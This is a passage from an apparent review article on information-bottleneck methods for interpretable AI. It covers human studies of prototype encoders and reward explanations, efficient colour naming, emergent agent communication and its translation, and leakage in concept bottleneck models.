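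Each participant answered three questions in random order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25.

| What participants saw | Tops, shoes, other | The ten original kinds | Three arbitrary groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical encoder, prototypes | 55 | 75 | 90 |
| Categorical encoder, error curve | 10 | 70 | 85 |
| Original VQ-VIB, prototypes | 10 | 90 | 90 |
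| Original VQ-VIB, error curve | 10 | 80 | 85 |

Only the first question tests the idea, because the finest encoder was the right answer to the other two. No coarse encoder had learned the arbitrary groups, which put pullovers, dresses and sneakers together. On the first question, 11 of 20 people (55 per cent) chose correctly using the categorical prototypes, compared with 2 of 20 using the error curve. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01), but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval for the prototype result runs from about 32 to 77 per cent. Peng and colleagues report a standard error of 6 percentage points, which looks too small because the usual formula gives 11.

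The error curve was also a weak baseline. It doesn't show which kinds of clothing an encoder has merged. Anyone who chooses the encoder with the lowest error chooses the wrong one, which may be why the score fell below chance. A fairer comparison would give people a list of the kinds of clothing that each encoder confuses.

Participants also had a lot of help from the instructions, which told them to pick the option with the fewest representations that could still tell the categories apart and included two worked examples. That rule is close to the definition of a minimal sufficient representation, so the study tests whether people can apply it to pictures. This is a more modest ability than knowing how much detail a task needs.

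Still, participants must have looked at what the prototypes depicted. The first and third questions both asked for three groups, so counting prototypes would have led to the same choice for both, but the right answers differed. Of the 20 people who saw the categorical prototypes, 18 answered the third question correctly and 11 answered the first correctly, so at least nine got both right. It is just as useful for a designer to know that people couldn't choose from the original VQ-VIB's blurry prototypes.

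It isn't clear how far this extends beyond small pictures of clothes. A decoder can draw an average shirt as a prototype, but Peng and colleagues note that prototypes are harder to draw for richer images. For iNaturalist, they showed the training photograph closest to each prototype instead. With a coarse encoder that has only two prototypes, one of these photographs shows a bird in its nest. A viewer could reasonably think that prototype stands for birds, when it stands for animals in general. A prototype for a robot's movements or forces would be even harder to draw.

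### Do people know which level they need?

Peng and colleagues assume that people naturally adopt the right level of abstraction for a task. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) offers some support. In that study, participants built a sequence of targets and could create reusable helpers along the way. A model that only compressed completed tasks could not fully explain which helpers people chose, which fits the idea that people also prepare for future tasks.

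The right level of detail can change during a task, however. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) proves that in some problems a fine representation is better while an agent is still discovering what matters, and a coarse one is better afterwards. A distinction available only in the fine representation can lead to a discovery that justifies the extra resources the representation needs. Once both representations serve the goal equally well, the coarse one is better because it needs fewer resources. A user who picks an encoder only once, at the start, would miss the benefit of switching.

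People also disagree about what belongs together. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) used a test in which people pick the odd one out of three images. Agreement between people on coarse distinctions was only about 62 per cent. Models fine-tuned on human-like similarity judgements matched the majority answer 66 to 69 per cent of the time. Unlike the entropy penalty, this kind of fine-tuning influences which things a model groups together, but the majority's grouping may not suit a particular user.

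### Explanations that cost effort to read

The same trade-off applies when compressing an explanation. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) explain an agent's reward function by grouping situations and telling a person the typical reward in each group. More groups convey more about the reward but take more effort to absorb.

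In their main task, X is a cell in a 5 × 5 grid, Y is the reward for entering it, and Z is the region to which the explanation assigns it. They generate the regions with the information bottleneck. They call I(Z;Y) informativeness, though here it measures only information about the reward. They score explanations by distortion instead of informativeness because rewards are numbers. Distortion is the mean squared error of the best guess at the reward given the region.

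They expected understanding to fall as distortion rises, and mental workload to rise with complexity, I(X;Z). If both hold, the explanation with the least distortion at a given number of bits should also give the best understanding for a given workload. A designer could then start from the workload a user will accept, convert it into bits, and look for the explanation of that size with the least distortion.

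One of their grids has its highest reward, +1, in a single cell, and the reward drops by a third with each step away from it. Some possible explanations of this grid compare as follows:

| Regions | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid as one region | 0 bits | 0.231 |
| Three bands: 0–1, 2–3, and 4 or more steps away | 1.50 bits | 0.035 |
| Five vertical strips | 2.32 bits | 0.116 |
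| A separate region for each distance | 2.54 bits | 0 |

The strips take more bits than the three bands and leave more than three times as much distortion. Sanneman and colleagues deliberately included such poor explanations, which they generated by using a cell's horizontal or vertical position as the target. Otherwise complexity and distortion would have varied together, and the researchers couldn't have separated their effects.

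Unlike mutual information, squared error also accounts for how much the merged rewards differ. In the study's second grid, every cell has its own random reward, so merging cells worth 0.9 and 0.8 loses exactly as much mutual information as merging cells worth 0.9 and −0.9, although the second merger makes a far worse explanation. The regions in the study did group similar rewards, which the bottleneck objective doesn't explain.

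### Measuring understanding and workload

Participants saw the regions as a heat map, which they used to rank parts of the grid by reward and to choose a path from a start to a goal that would collect as much reward as possible. The ranking score is the number of pairwise comparisons that the person's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B, the rankings share two of four distinct comparisons, for a score of 0.5. The path score is 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst. Participants also rated their workload by answering the six questions of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort, frustration and similar demands.

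A second experiment used 122 colours instead of cells, and each colour's reward depended on how much blue it contained. Each experiment had 45 participants after exclusions, and each participant saw one smoothly varying reward function and one irregular one. The explanations had one to eight regions. The table gives rank correlations.

| Reward function | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
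|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, irregular | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

Correlations without a note are significant at p < 0.001. Some tests appear to have been one-sided, because two nearly equal correlations have p-values of 0.13 and 0.06. When Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two reward functions in each experiment and accounted for differences between individuals, workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments.

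A correlation of −0.97 is remarkably strong for human answers, and it probably reflects the maps more than the people. If everyone reads the colours correctly, a map closer to the true reward will produce a ranking closer to the truth. The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. The fitted line for the grids gives an average ranking score of 0.35 at zero distortion, but by the printed formula even a random ranking would score about a third, unless the scoring handled ties in a way the formula omits. The path task is harder for people, and there the correlation was weaker on the grids and undetectable for colours. In the colour experiment, participants had to apply what they learned from the map to a separate grid, and some found the best path by luck.

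The effect on workload is easier to judge from the fitted lines:

grids: workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × bits

colours: workload = 156.2 + 39.4 × bits

According to these lines, a colour map with a single region, which conveys no information, is as demanding as a grid explanation with 2.3 bits. The layout and the task seem to affect effort about as much as the full range of complexity tested on the grids. More complex explanations also had more regions, so the effort may have come from counting and comparing regions rather than from the number of bits.

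### When more detail makes things easier

Sanneman and colleagues warn that the relation may not be linear, because an explanation can become so coarse that it takes more effort to interpret. Other experiments also suggest that the relation may not be linear. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study with 213 participants, found that adding explanations to an optimization task lowered mental demand, whichever of three formats people saw. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study on breast cancer care, more explanation generally lowered mental demand too, but the most complex and detailed version raised it.

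These results don't contradict the grid experiments, where the tasks took almost no thought if the map was blank. A clinician has to make a diagnosis with or without an explanation, so an explanation can reduce the total effort even though reading it takes some. One response is to adjust the detail for each user. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes COGAM, a model that changes the complexity of an explanation according to the user's cognitive load.

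The way an explanation is shortened also affects how people perform with it. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared two ways of simplifying the reasons a rule-based program gives for its decisions. Participants read why two flowers, mushrooms or cacti belonged to a category, and then classified six new ones without help. They answered more accurately when similar details were clustered, so that "lives in water" and "lives in mud" became "lives in water or mud", and faster when details were removed. Counting bits would not distinguish these effects, because both methods would count as compression.

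Saribatur and colleagues call a detail irrelevant if a program simplified to leave it out gives corresponding answers for every case in a chosen set. In their example, a flower has a scent only if its leaves are spiky, it needs water, and its head is larger than its leaves. Since every flower in the set is spiky, the explanation can omit spikiness. A reader could then wrongly conclude that a smooth-leaved flower has a scent. The robot in the white tablecloth example made the opposite mistake, relying on a detail that didn't matter, but both mistakes come from examples that vary too little.

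### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Peng and colleagues consider a representation interpretable if people can look at its prototypes and judge which tasks it will suit. Participants did not have to say what an individual code meant or predict how the model would classify a particular shirt. Sanneman and colleagues consider an explanation successful if people can use it to rank rewards and plan a route without too much effort. This is closer to a test of understanding, but the agent itself uses the full reward function, not the regions, which exist only for the reader.

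The clothing study used the model's actual representation and required little of its readers. The grid study required more, but its readers saw a simplified account. Neither study measured whether the groups matched the aspects a person already had in mind, φ_H. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They assumed one true reward function, so their method alone can't serve users who value different things.

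### Robots that ask about one feature

Nobody appears to have repeated the clothing study or tried its method on a robot. The closest work on robots lets people influence which details the robot represents, rather than how many. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) use a language model to infer what a person cares about from changes in the person's behaviour and build a representation for the robot accordingly. When the inference is uncertain, the system can request the person's input. The researchers tested the method in simulation, in a user study, and on a Spot robot that moved around and handled objects.

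In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants guided a robot by hand to correct what it had learned. In one condition the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, such as a laptop or a nearby person, and in the other it only demonstrated its current plan. Workload was low in both conditions, and the explanation had no clear effect on it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people compared possible robot behaviours, and explanations reduced perceived workload (p = 0.002), but the study had only 12 participants.

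If the robot asks a person about a named feature, it can recover a distinction that none of its saved encoders makes, which isn't possible when the person only chooses a level of detail. But the robot must be able to detect the feature and have a reason to suspect that it matters.

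## Codes that agents and people can share

When a robot asks a person about a laptop by name, it relies on both of them using the word "laptop" for the same things. Such words are compressed codes. People can distinguish far more shades of green than they have everyday names for, so calling something "green" leaves out much of what the speaker sees. Cognitive scientists have found that many languages compress colours into words almost as efficiently as the information bottleneck permits. If human vocabularies follow the bottleneck's trade-off, agents trained under the same trade-off might invent codes that people can understand, or that at least translate easily into human words.

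### Colour naming as a bottleneck

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, model colour naming as a game between a speaker and an ideal listener. The speaker looks at a colour chip. Because colour perception is imprecise, the speaker's meaning M is a Gaussian cloud of colours centred on the chip. The cloud lies in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. Its width is a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The speaker then picks a word W, which can vary for the same meaning. The listener averages the clouds for which the speaker might have used that word, weighted by their probability.

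An efficient naming system minimizes

I(M;W) − β I(W;Y)

where Y is a colour drawn from the speaker's cloud. The complexity of the system is I(M;W), and its informativeness is I(W;Y). With M̂ for the cloud that the listener ends up with,

I(W;Y) = I(M;Y) − average KL(M‖M̂)

The choice of words can't change I(M;Y), so a system is more informative when it brings the listener's cloud closer to the speaker's. As in the mug task, the best system at a low β uses a single word for everything. As β grows without limit, every chip gets its own word.

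A small example shows which groupings the objective favours. Four equally common colours lie around the hue circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue. The speaker's cloud gives the colour itself a probability of 0.6 and each of its two neighbours 0.2. The last column gives the success rate in a game where both players see the colours perfectly and the listener must pick the named colour from two different ones.

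| Colours that share a word | I(M;W) | I(W;Y) | Success in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 bits | 0 | 50% |
| Red and yellow; green and blue | 1 bit | 0.278 | 83% |
| Yellow and green; blue and red | 1 bit | 0.278 | 83% |
| Red and green; yellow and blue | 1 bit | 0.029 | 83% |
| Yellow, green and blue; red has its own | 0.811 bits | 0.208 | 75% |
| None | 2 bits | 0.629 | 100% |

Giving neighbours the same name is almost ten times as informative as pairing opposites, for the same number of bits.

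Most of the data came from the World Color Survey, which *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes. In the survey, an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colour chips one at a time. Zaslavsky and colleagues also analysed American English. For each language, they estimated how often speakers used each word for each chip, then calculated the language's complexity and informativeness. They found the β at which the language came closest to the optimum and divided the remaining gap by β to express it in bits of informativeness. The average gap was 0.18 bits.

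They also compared each language's categories with those of the optimal system at the same β, using a score called gNID. When every colour has one definite name, the formula behind the score is

1 − I(W₁;W₂) / max[H(W₁), H(W₂)]

where W₁ and W₂ are the names of the same colour in the two systems. The score is 0 if both draw the same boundaries, whatever the words sound like, and 1 if the name in one system gives no information about the name in the other. In the table above, the system that groups red with yellow and green with blue scores 0.5 against the system with four words. gNID extends the formula to colours that speakers name inconsistently. Real languages had an average score of 0.18 against their optimal counterparts.

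These counterparts differ from one another only in β, so in the model a language with few colour words and one with many can both be efficient solutions, at different levels of complexity. The model also requires an estimate of how often people want to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues made from naming data. To keep this from inflating the results, they calculated the scores on languages left out of the estimate.

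Tucker and colleagues cite similar findings for names of artefacts and animals, pronoun systems and grammatical markers.

### Other explanations for the fit

A colour category is convex if every colour that lies between two of its members also belongs to it. Languages may be near the optimum because of a pressure for efficiency, or because their categories are convex for some other reason. It is hard to tell which, since the efficient systems in the example are also the ones that group neighbouring colours. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* explains that an earlier account by Terry Regier and colleagues looked for partitions that place similar colours together and dissimilar ones apart. That account didn't count bits.

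Zaslavsky and colleagues tested their model against a rival, but the result doesn't show that efficiency, as opposed to convexity, shaped the colour categories, because both models favour grouping similar colours. The rival measures informativeness in the same way, but it measures complexity by the number of common colour words. Languages fell 0.70 bits short of its optimum, and the average gNID was 0.47. Counting words ignores how consistently people use them. Under the rival, a language with six common words has a complexity of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, even if its speakers disagree so often that the words carry only half as much information about the colour. The rival then compares the language with the best possible six-word system, which has sharp boundaries. The bottleneck's better fit is therefore a reason to measure complexity by the information that words carry instead of by their number.

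Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, argue that efficient colour categories are a general property of communication with discrete signals and don't depend on specific features of human biology. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, ask whether languages become efficient as people learn them or as they use them. They discuss an argument that learners favour only simplicity, so the pressure to be informative must come from use.

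The choice of target matters here too. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* compresses the average colour of an object in a photograph, using the kind of object, such as an apple or a banana, as the target Y. This produced some recognizable colour classes but was only partly successful.

The ideal listener is another simplification. Brown and Lindsey (2023), in *The color communication game*, tested real listeners with 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers. One person in each pair named 30 colour samples, and the other guessed which sample each name referred to. Even without the names, the guesses showed that people understood the colours in categories.

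### What agents invent when only success counts

In research on emergent communication, artificial agents start without a shared language and develop one while solving a task together. Typically, a speaker observes something that a listener needs to know, and both receive a reward when the listener acts on it correctly. In the usual setup, the reward doesn't depend on whether people could follow the agents' code.

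In the last column of the colour table, pairing red with green wins the game as often as pairing red with yellow, because success depends only on how often the two colours on offer share a name. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) proves more generally that codes whose messages have no consistent meaning can be optimal for distinguishing a target from alternatives, but not for reconstructing it.

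Agents can differ from people in even more ways when they communicate about pictures. According to *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, agents that only have to pick out one picture can end up communicating through spurious features that people can't interpret. Their codes also tend to be non-compositional, meaning that the parts of a message don't combine systematically into its meaning. The codes often lack human languages' tendency to use short words for common meanings.

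Agents can also develop a code that is sensible but too narrow. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, describe a passenger who has two words to tell an inattentive driver the steering wheel's angle. Suppose all angles are equally likely and anything within 10 degrees of straight is acceptable. One word for "straight" and one for "veering" are enough to tell the driver whether the angle is acceptable. But "veering" covers 340 of the 360 degrees and doesn't distinguish left from right. A driver who guesses the angle from these words has a root-mean-square error of about 95 degrees, only slightly better than the 104 degrees with no message.

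Dividing the circle in half reduces the error to 52 degrees. A left-right division helps with turning but is useless for checking whether the wheel is straight. A front-back division is equally informative and a little more useful for that check, because hearing "front" raises the chance that the wheel is acceptable from about 6 to 11 per cent. A designer who cares about the driving task therefore has to consider utility as well as informativeness.

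### Adding informativeness and complexity

Tucker and colleagues train agents with the discrete VQ-VIB encoder to maximize utility and informativeness while minimizing complexity, weighting the three terms by λ_U, λ_I and λ_C. Agents trained only to minimize complexity stay silent, while agents trained only to maximize informativeness describe everything. Tucker and colleagues argue that human languages lie somewhere between these extremes and a purely task-specific code.

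Tucker and colleagues first tested this in a two-dimensional world where the listener had to reach a target only the speaker could identify. The speaker sent one message at the start, and the reward fell as the listener's distance from the target grew. As they raised the complexity penalty, the speaker divided the map into fewer and larger regions, and similar messages referred to nearby places. They compare this to people choosing between GPS coordinates and "north". With no complexity penalty, raising λ_I made the agents learn faster and earn higher rewards.

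Raising the number of available messages from 9 to 100 also improved the VQ-VIB agents, bringing them close to agents that could send any vector. Two other kinds of agent with discrete messages improved much less.

The colour experiments used the 330 chips of the World Color Survey. The speaker saw a colour with some noise, and the listener chose between that colour and a distractor. The agents could use up to 330 different messages. Once the agents played well, Tucker and colleagues gradually raised λ_C and recorded the codes that developed. At low complexity, the agents used only five messages, for broad groups of colours. For each of the 110 languages, the researchers found the agents' code with the lowest gNID.

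| Colour codes | Average gNID to human languages | Average gap from the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, all three pressures | 0.16 | 0.03 bits |
| One-hot, all three pressures | 0.16 | 0.05 bits |
| VQ-VIB, utility only | 0.42 | 0.11 bits |
| Optimal bottleneck codes | 0.18 | 0 |

A one-hot message is a list of zeros with a single one, so no two different messages are more alike than any other two. One-hot agents matched human languages as well as VQ-VIB agents did under the same pressures, so the training pressures explain the match better than the architecture does. The gap in the main table of the 2025 paper, 0.42 for one-hot agents and 0.15 for VQ-VIB, doesn't contradict this, because those one-hot agents were trained for utility alone.

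Two features of the comparison favour the agents trained under all three pressures. First, raising λ_C produced a series of codes, and a language needed to resemble only one of them, while the utility-only agents settled on a narrow range. Second, the agents perceived colours through CIELAB and encountered them with frequencies that Zaslavsky and colleagues had estimated from human naming. So the experiment shows that agents can arrive at human-like boundaries given a human-like colour space, but not that they would do so with, say, the raw output of a robot's camera.

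### Efficient codes that aren't human-like

Chaabouni and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the utility-only agents' poor score. They trained agents on a colour-discrimination game with generic deep-learning methods, and the complexity and accuracy of the agents' codes were distributed much like those of human languages. They found that the codes' efficiency depended crucially on discrete messages.

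Tucker and colleagues obtained a variety of codes by changing one weight. They point out that the earlier study did so by adjusting the conditions by hand, for example by choosing dissimilar distractors or adding noise to the messages. The two studies also emphasize different measurements. Two codes can have the same complexity and informativeness but different boundaries. In the four-colour example, grouping red with yellow and grouping yellow with green give the same values in every column, yet the gNID between the two systems is 1, the greatest possible distance.

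The utility-only agents also show that a code can be efficient without dividing up colours the way people do. Their codes were 0.11 bits from the optimum on average, closer than human languages at 0.18 bits, assuming the two papers calculated the gap in the same way.

VQ-VIB does have an advantage in that distances between its messages correlate more strongly with distances between the colours they refer to. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) found an r² of 0.97 for VQ-VIB and 0.76 for one-hot messages. Any two different one-hot messages are equally far apart, so the 0.76 presumably comes from the contrast between pairs of colours that share a message and pairs that don't.

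At higher complexity, the VQ-VIB messages formed a hue circle with black and white in the middle. When people judge how similar colour words are, their judgements also form a hue circle. With this arrangement, a listener who confuses two neighbouring messages will still think of a similar colour, so misunderstandings are less serious.

### Names for photographs

Colours are a convenient test because researchers can list them all and measure the distances between them. For a more open-ended domain, the 2025 paper uses ManyNames, a set of 25,000 images. People supplied about 36 English names for each image. Most called one picture "bird", for example, but others called it "duck". Across the set, 442 names were the most common answer for at least one image. Tucker and colleagues randomly chose a fifth of these names and trained the agents on pictures with those names. They then tested the agents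 on pictures that nobody had given any of the training names.

In training, the speaker described one of two pictures with different common names, and the listener chose between them. The agents could have won with one message for each common name. A larger λ_I encouraged them to convey more than the common name, and it improved their performance on unfamiliar pictures. When λ_I was 0.1, several messages referred mostly to shirts. At a higher value, the agents had messages for doughnuts and for horses, and they described a picture of a sheep, which had not appeared in training, with a message close to those for dogs and horses. Tucker and colleagues compare this to young children applying a word they know to a new object.

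VQ-VIB agents can also combine several tokens into one message. With four tokens and 32 pictures to choose from, they were right about 60 per cent of the time on unfamiliar pictures, more than three times as often as one-hot agents. Guessing would succeed 3 per cent of the time. But longer messages made the codes more complex and less like human language.

### Translating between agents and English

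A translator can learn from pairs of messages and English names for the same picture, and the number of pairs it needs depends on how the code is organized. If a code has 330 one-hot messages, a linear translator has to learn each one separately, which takes at least 330 pairs. But if the messages are points in a three-dimensional space, and a linear map plus a shift takes each one to the point for its English word, four suitable pairs determine the translation of all 330. No real code will fit this perfectly, but the example shows why a well-organized code could need far fewer human labels. Tucker and colleagues hope robots will be able to learn to communicate with a particular partner from a small amount of labelled data.

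In the ManyNames experiment, the researchers fitted a linear map between the agents' messages and GloVe, a published set of vectors for English words in which words with similar uses lie close together. They then simulated an English speaker by picking one of the names that people had given the target picture. The map converted the name's vector into the agents' space, and the trained listener used the result to choose a picture.

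Accuracy improved as the agents' code became more informative, but levelled off once the code was about as informative as the English names. If the speaker says only "bird", the listener gains nothing from having a separate message for ducks. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* reports a similar threshold for complexity. More complex codes improved the results of simulated English speakers and trained agents, but only until the codes were as complex as English.

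Tucker and colleagues also compared the two spaces without a translator. They took 100 pictures, measured the distances between all pairs in each space, and correlated the two sets of distances. The rank correlation was about zero for uninformative codes and highest when the agents' code was as informative as English. It fell for more informative codes, although translated messages remained about as useful for picking the right picture. The extra detail apparently made the organization of the code less like that of English.

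These results suggest that a designer could choose how much to compress by matching the level of detail in people's own vocabulary. The designer could estimate that level from recorded names, whereas in Peng and colleagues' method a person picks it by looking at prototypes. But a vocabulary recorded in one setting may be too coarse for another. For example, a robot could not work out from a name such as "mug" which way the handle should point.

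The translation tests used a simulated speaker rather than a live person, with names taken from people's labels for pictures. The speaker couldn't try a different word if the listener chose wrongly. The game tested translation only from English into the agents' code, so nobody had to understand what an agent said. In their 2022 conference paper, Tucker and colleagues called experiments with people a natural next step. *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams*, a thesis on agents that learn to communicate sparingly, included human participants. It found that people learned to work best with agents that used discrete messages, which supports the choice of a discrete code but not any particular way of compressing it.

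Human languages divide up meanings differently, so translators can seldom just swap one word for another. *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) treats the translation of spatial prepositions as an information bottleneck problem, assuming that translators aim to preserve the meaning exactly. An agent's code may likewise split one English category in two or merge several.

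*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) translates agents' messages into English without any paired examples. In one example, taken from the 1,000 translations that best matched their captions, the message was the symbol s35, then s40 five times, then s32. The picture's caption was "A woman on a court with a tennis racket", but the translation said "man" instead of "woman". The translation is fluent and otherwise right, so a reader who couldn't see the picture would have no reason to doubt that it showed a man. Perhaps the message didn't record whether the player was a man or a woman, and the translator supplied the word that was more common in its training data. A designer who relies on translated messages to find out what an agent knows would need to check which details came from the agent.

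### Words in context

People choose different words for the same thing depending on what else is around. "The bird" is enough to pick out a duck beside a dog, but not beside a swan. Context can make messages shorter, but it can also remove the need to describe anything. If both players in the colour game see the two colours in the same order, the speaker can win every round by saying "first" or "second", which carry no information about colour.

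Tucker and colleagues had tried a version of the colour game in which the speaker also saw the distractor, and got results similar to the basic game's. The 2024 extension, *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, makes context central by training agents in particular situations and then examining the general vocabulary that develops. In experiments with natural photographs, the vocabulary developed key human-like properties when agents were under pressure both to succeed in the context and to meet the general demands of informativeness and complexity.

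*The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* also studies context and utility, but distinguishes two timescales. Agents can take the situation into account when they use an existing code in a single exchange, and the situations they repeatedly encounter can influence which code develops. A household robot that learned its code in a tidy test kitchen could therefore lack words for distinctions that matter in a cluttered one.

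Large language models learn from human text instead of inventing a code, so a model that names colours efficiently may have copied an efficient system from its training data. The copied system would be useful for communicating with people, but it would be weak evidence that a pressure for compression had shaped the model's categories. It also wouldn't show whether the model organizes colours internally in the way its words suggest.

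*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2025) compares people, large language models and agents that invent their own codes. It identifies communicative success, the effort of producing a message and the ease of learning a language as important pressures. The bottleneck used for colour naming leaves out the last two. If English swapped the words "red" and "blue", its score would stay the same, but every speaker would have to relearn both words.

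## Bottlenecks on human concepts and in explanations of trained models

In a concept bottleneck model, the designer first lists concepts that people already have words for, such as "the mug is full". The model predicts those concepts from its observations and then predicts the answer from the concepts alone. When agents invent their own code, by contrast, people have to find out afterwards what its messages mean.

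Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. One network gives each concept a score, and another, usually much smaller, turns the scores into a label. People have to annotate every training example with both the concepts and the label. A designer can train the label network on the true concepts (independent training), train it on the scores from an already trained concept network (sequential training), or train both networks together (joint training). Scores can be soft, like a probability of 0.7, or hard, meaning yes or no.

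For a robot, the listed concepts could be the aspects in φ_H. If the robot mistook a full mug for an empty one, its user could see the wrong score, correct it, and have the label network recompute the answer. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

### How a concept score leaks

Take the person who says "slow down" exactly when the mug is full and the laptop is near, and leave out the tablecloth, so that there are four equally likely scenes. The model has only one concept, "the mug is full". A label network that knew the true concept and nothing else would be right at most 75 per cent of the time, because with a full mug it would have to guess about the laptop. Joint training can get around this with soft scores:

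| Scene | Score for "full" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Full, laptop near | 0.9 | slow down |
| Full, laptop far | 0.7 | silence |
| Empty, laptop near | 0.3 | silence |
| Empty, laptop far | 0.1 | silence |

A threshold of 0.5 on the score classifies the concept perfectly, and a threshold of 0.8 classifies the label perfectly. The score holds two bits about the scene, including one about the laptop, which isn't part of the score's name. This is called concept leakage, and training for accurate concepts does little to prevent it. If the two full scenes had scores of 0.999 and 0.99, their average concept loss would be less than 0.006 nats, but the label network could still distinguish them.

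Leakage can also cause a correct intervention to produce a wrong answer. Suppose the model mistakes a full mug far from the laptop for an empty one and gives "full" a score of 0.1. It correctly stays silent. The user then corrects the concept to "full", and the program has to replace the score with a number that stands for "full". The usual choice, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is the 95th percentile of the scores, which is 0.9 here. The label network treats 0.9 as a full mug next to a laptop and predicts "slow down", which is wrong because the mug is far from the laptop.

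Despite its name, a standard concept bottleneck model does not limit the information in its concept scores. Training rewards each score Z_j for predicting its concept C_j, which raises I(Z_j;C_j). This pushes the score towards being sufficient for the concept, but not towards being minimal. Almudévar and colleagues point out that a single score could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement of predicting its concept.

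### A penalty on what the concept leaves unexplained

The minimal concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues adds a penalty on I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information that a score Z_j contains about the input X once the true concept C_j is known. This penalty has the same form as the one in the conditional entropy bottleneck, with a concept in place of the label.

For a yes/no concept, the method sets a target of +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The encoder outputs a Gaussian score with a variance of 1, and the penalty is the KL divergence between that Gaussian and one centred on the target, which equals half the squared distance between their means. If the encoder places "full, near" at 3.5 and "full, far" at 2.5, and empty mugs at −3.5 and −2.5, the average penalty is 0.125 nats. This is an upper bound on the information the score contains about anything besides fullness, so the score contains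 at most 0.18 bits of it. The targets also provide the values to use when intervening on the concept.

To measure leakage, the researchers left some known attributes off the concept list. They then estimated the share of uncertainty about those attributes that the scores removed beyond what the true concepts removed. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the label is an object's shape and the attributes in the table are the colours of the floor and wall. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. All figures are percentages.

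| Model | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 45.5 | 100 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.1 | 100 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5 | 100 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
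| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 30.1 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The weak penalty removed nearly all information about the colours in Shapes3D, yet the model still classified every shape correctly. The listed concepts alone seem to allow only about 30 per cent accuracy, so the scores must still have encoded the shape itself. The leakage measure tested for the colours, so it did not detect this. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed very little. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for such varied images, so their claim to have built a true bottleneck holds much better for artificial scenes than for photographs.

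Concept accuracy hardly changed (on CUB it fell from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent under the strong penalty). Label accuracy fell, as one would expect when the concept list is incomplete. The researchers suggest adding an unnamed variable for the information the concepts lack. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid models that already have such a side channel. One of them, CB-LLM, trains the channel to exclude information about the named concepts. A reader of the concept scores would still miss any part of the decision that came through the unnamed variable, but the scores would mean what their names suggest.

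In the intervention tests, standard models sometimes made more errors after several corrections. Minimal models with weak or medium penalties improved most with corrections on CIFAR-10 and CUB. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs where all the models leaked little, the methods were nearly indistinguishable.

### A penalty on everything the scores contain

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalize the total information in the concept layer. In their notation C is the layer of predicted concepts and Z the network's features before that layer, and they maximize

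I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

so β weights compression. In training, the first term becomes the loss for predicting the true concepts and the second becomes the loss for predicting the label.

The mug example shows that much depends on where the penalty is applied. The table lists four possible scores for the concept "full", with information in bits.

| Values the score distinguishes | About the concept | About the label | About the scene | About the scene, beyond the concept |
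|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full; empty | 1 | 0.311 | 1 | 0 |
| Full and near; full and far; empty | 1 | 0.811 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
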